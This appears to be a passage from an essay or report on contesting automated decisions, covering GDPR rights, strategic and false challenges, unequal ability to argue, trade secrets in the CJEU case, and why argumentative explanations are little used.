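### Who may change the rules

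The GDPR's right to contest applies to the decision about one person. Article 22 does not require a bank that loses a dispute to change the rule for later applicants, so the right covers only local contestability. Global contestability depends on the bank's own procedures, regulators or collective action.

A bank could let a loan officer correct disputed facts and have a committee decide on new rules and priorities. Some rules come from outside the organisation. Schmude and colleagues' experts pointed out that politicians may set the values a welfare agency has to apply, so a successful challenge to a rule would have to reach those politicians. The experts thought class actions and campaigns by civil society organisations were more promising than individual complaints for changing how a system treats whole groups, but that the EU had explored such options too little.

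Schmude and colleagues recommend involving affected people before a system is built, if necessary through citizens' assemblies or groups that represent them. A readable policy would let such an assembly discuss the rules themselves. Successful challengers should not each get to write a new rule, because the policy would then change back and forth, as it does when coaches disagree.

Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions, not the people they make decisions about, should be responsible for checking whether those decisions are legitimate. They compare leaving this responsibility with individuals to cookie notices, which give people formal control but lead many to give up their rights. If the bank were responsible, it would look for other applicants whose guarantors it lost as soon as one applicant proved the error.

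### False and strategic challenges

Some of the experts worried that an agency with a good appeals procedure would be overwhelmed. If one in ten of the households that CAF flags each year contested the decision, the agency would have to handle 10,000 cases. One expert thought people have a duty of good faith not to use appeals merely to delay a decision they know is acceptable.

A policy could reduce the work by immediately computing whether a claim, if true, would change the decision. Staff could then concentrate on checking the claims that would. They would still have to read objections to the policy itself, because a policy with no rule about rent payments will treat every rent record as irrelevant.

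False evidence is a greater danger when one fact can reverse a decision. An applicant who knows the guarantor rule could forge a signature or ask a friend with no money to sign. The bank can check signatures and add a condition about the guarantor's income. Other strategic behaviour is harmless or even useful. Someone who pays her rent on time for years because the policy rewards it has probably become a safer borrower.

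Secrecy does not prevent strategic behaviour. One expert noted that people who have no control over a system adapt their behaviour to how they think it works. But Huang and Grote warn that openness can increase inequality, because privileged people are better able to use knowledge of how a system works to get the result they want.

### Unequal ability to argue

People also differ in how well they can argue their own case. Huang and Grote compare an affected person to a patient with an unexplained headache. The patient knows her daily life but not which details are relevant, so the doctor has to ask the right questions. A case worker could do the same for someone like Behm, who may not have realised that his illness was relevant to the personality test.

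A policy can take over some of this work, because the system can prompt people for any fact that its rules mention, such as a guarantor. If no rule mentions rent payments, a person with ten years of punctual payments would still need the confidence to raise them, or a case worker who had seen the argument succeed before.

The bank could limit the advantage of skilled challengers by applying each successful argument to everyone it fits. After adding the rent rule, it could rerun the policy on past refusals and contact the people whose result changed. This requires the bank to keep its old records, or to ask past applicants about their rent if that was never recorded. It would also be expensive, which may make the bank more reluctant to accept the argument.

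### Trade secrets

A bank may object that its lending rules are a trade secret. The CJEU held in the phone contract case that a company can't simply refuse an explanation on this ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out applying an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret.

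This procedure protects applicants from a blanket refusal, but it can take longer than most people would wait for a phone contract. In CK's case, the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the court order of October 2019.

A policy worsens the conflict because its rules are easy to copy. Each explanation of a single decision reveals only a few rules, but a competitor could collect many explanations and reconstruct much of the policy. The bank could reasonably show some details only to a regulator, such as the exact signs it uses to detect fraud. It would have a much weaker case for hiding the rule that a guarantor outweighs a short credit history, since applicants need to know that rule to correct their records.

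### Why argumentative explanations are little used

Kampik and colleagues criticise their own field in a paper that followed a workshop discussion among argumentation researchers. They find that argumentation has had no major success in a commercial product, a public service or another science. In one of the few applied projects, researchers have worked with the Dutch police on a system for online fraud reports that explains its conclusions through arguments.

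One reason is that hardly any organisations use argumentation to make decisions. Other explanation methods can be added to the many black boxes already in use, but argumentation researchers would have to persuade a bank, for example, to replace its decision system. Better explanations would have to be part of the bank's reason for switching.

Software is another obstacle. Some programs for reasoning with arguments are fairly mature, but most tools for explaining the results are prototypes that only specialists can use. Researchers also tend to study mathematical properties, such as the smallest set of arguments that guarantees an outcome, without asking whether users want explanations with those properties. They mostly publish where reviewers already believe in argumentation. Kampik and colleagues recommend working with psychologists and experts in particular fields, using more realistic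 data, building better software and publishing where other researchers will demand convincing evidence.

The law currently gives banks little reason to adopt readable policies. Writing and maintaining a policy costs far more than generating a counterfactual, and the CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation. Banks would have a much stronger reason to adopt readable policies if a court or regulator decided that an explanation must also help people find errors in their records.
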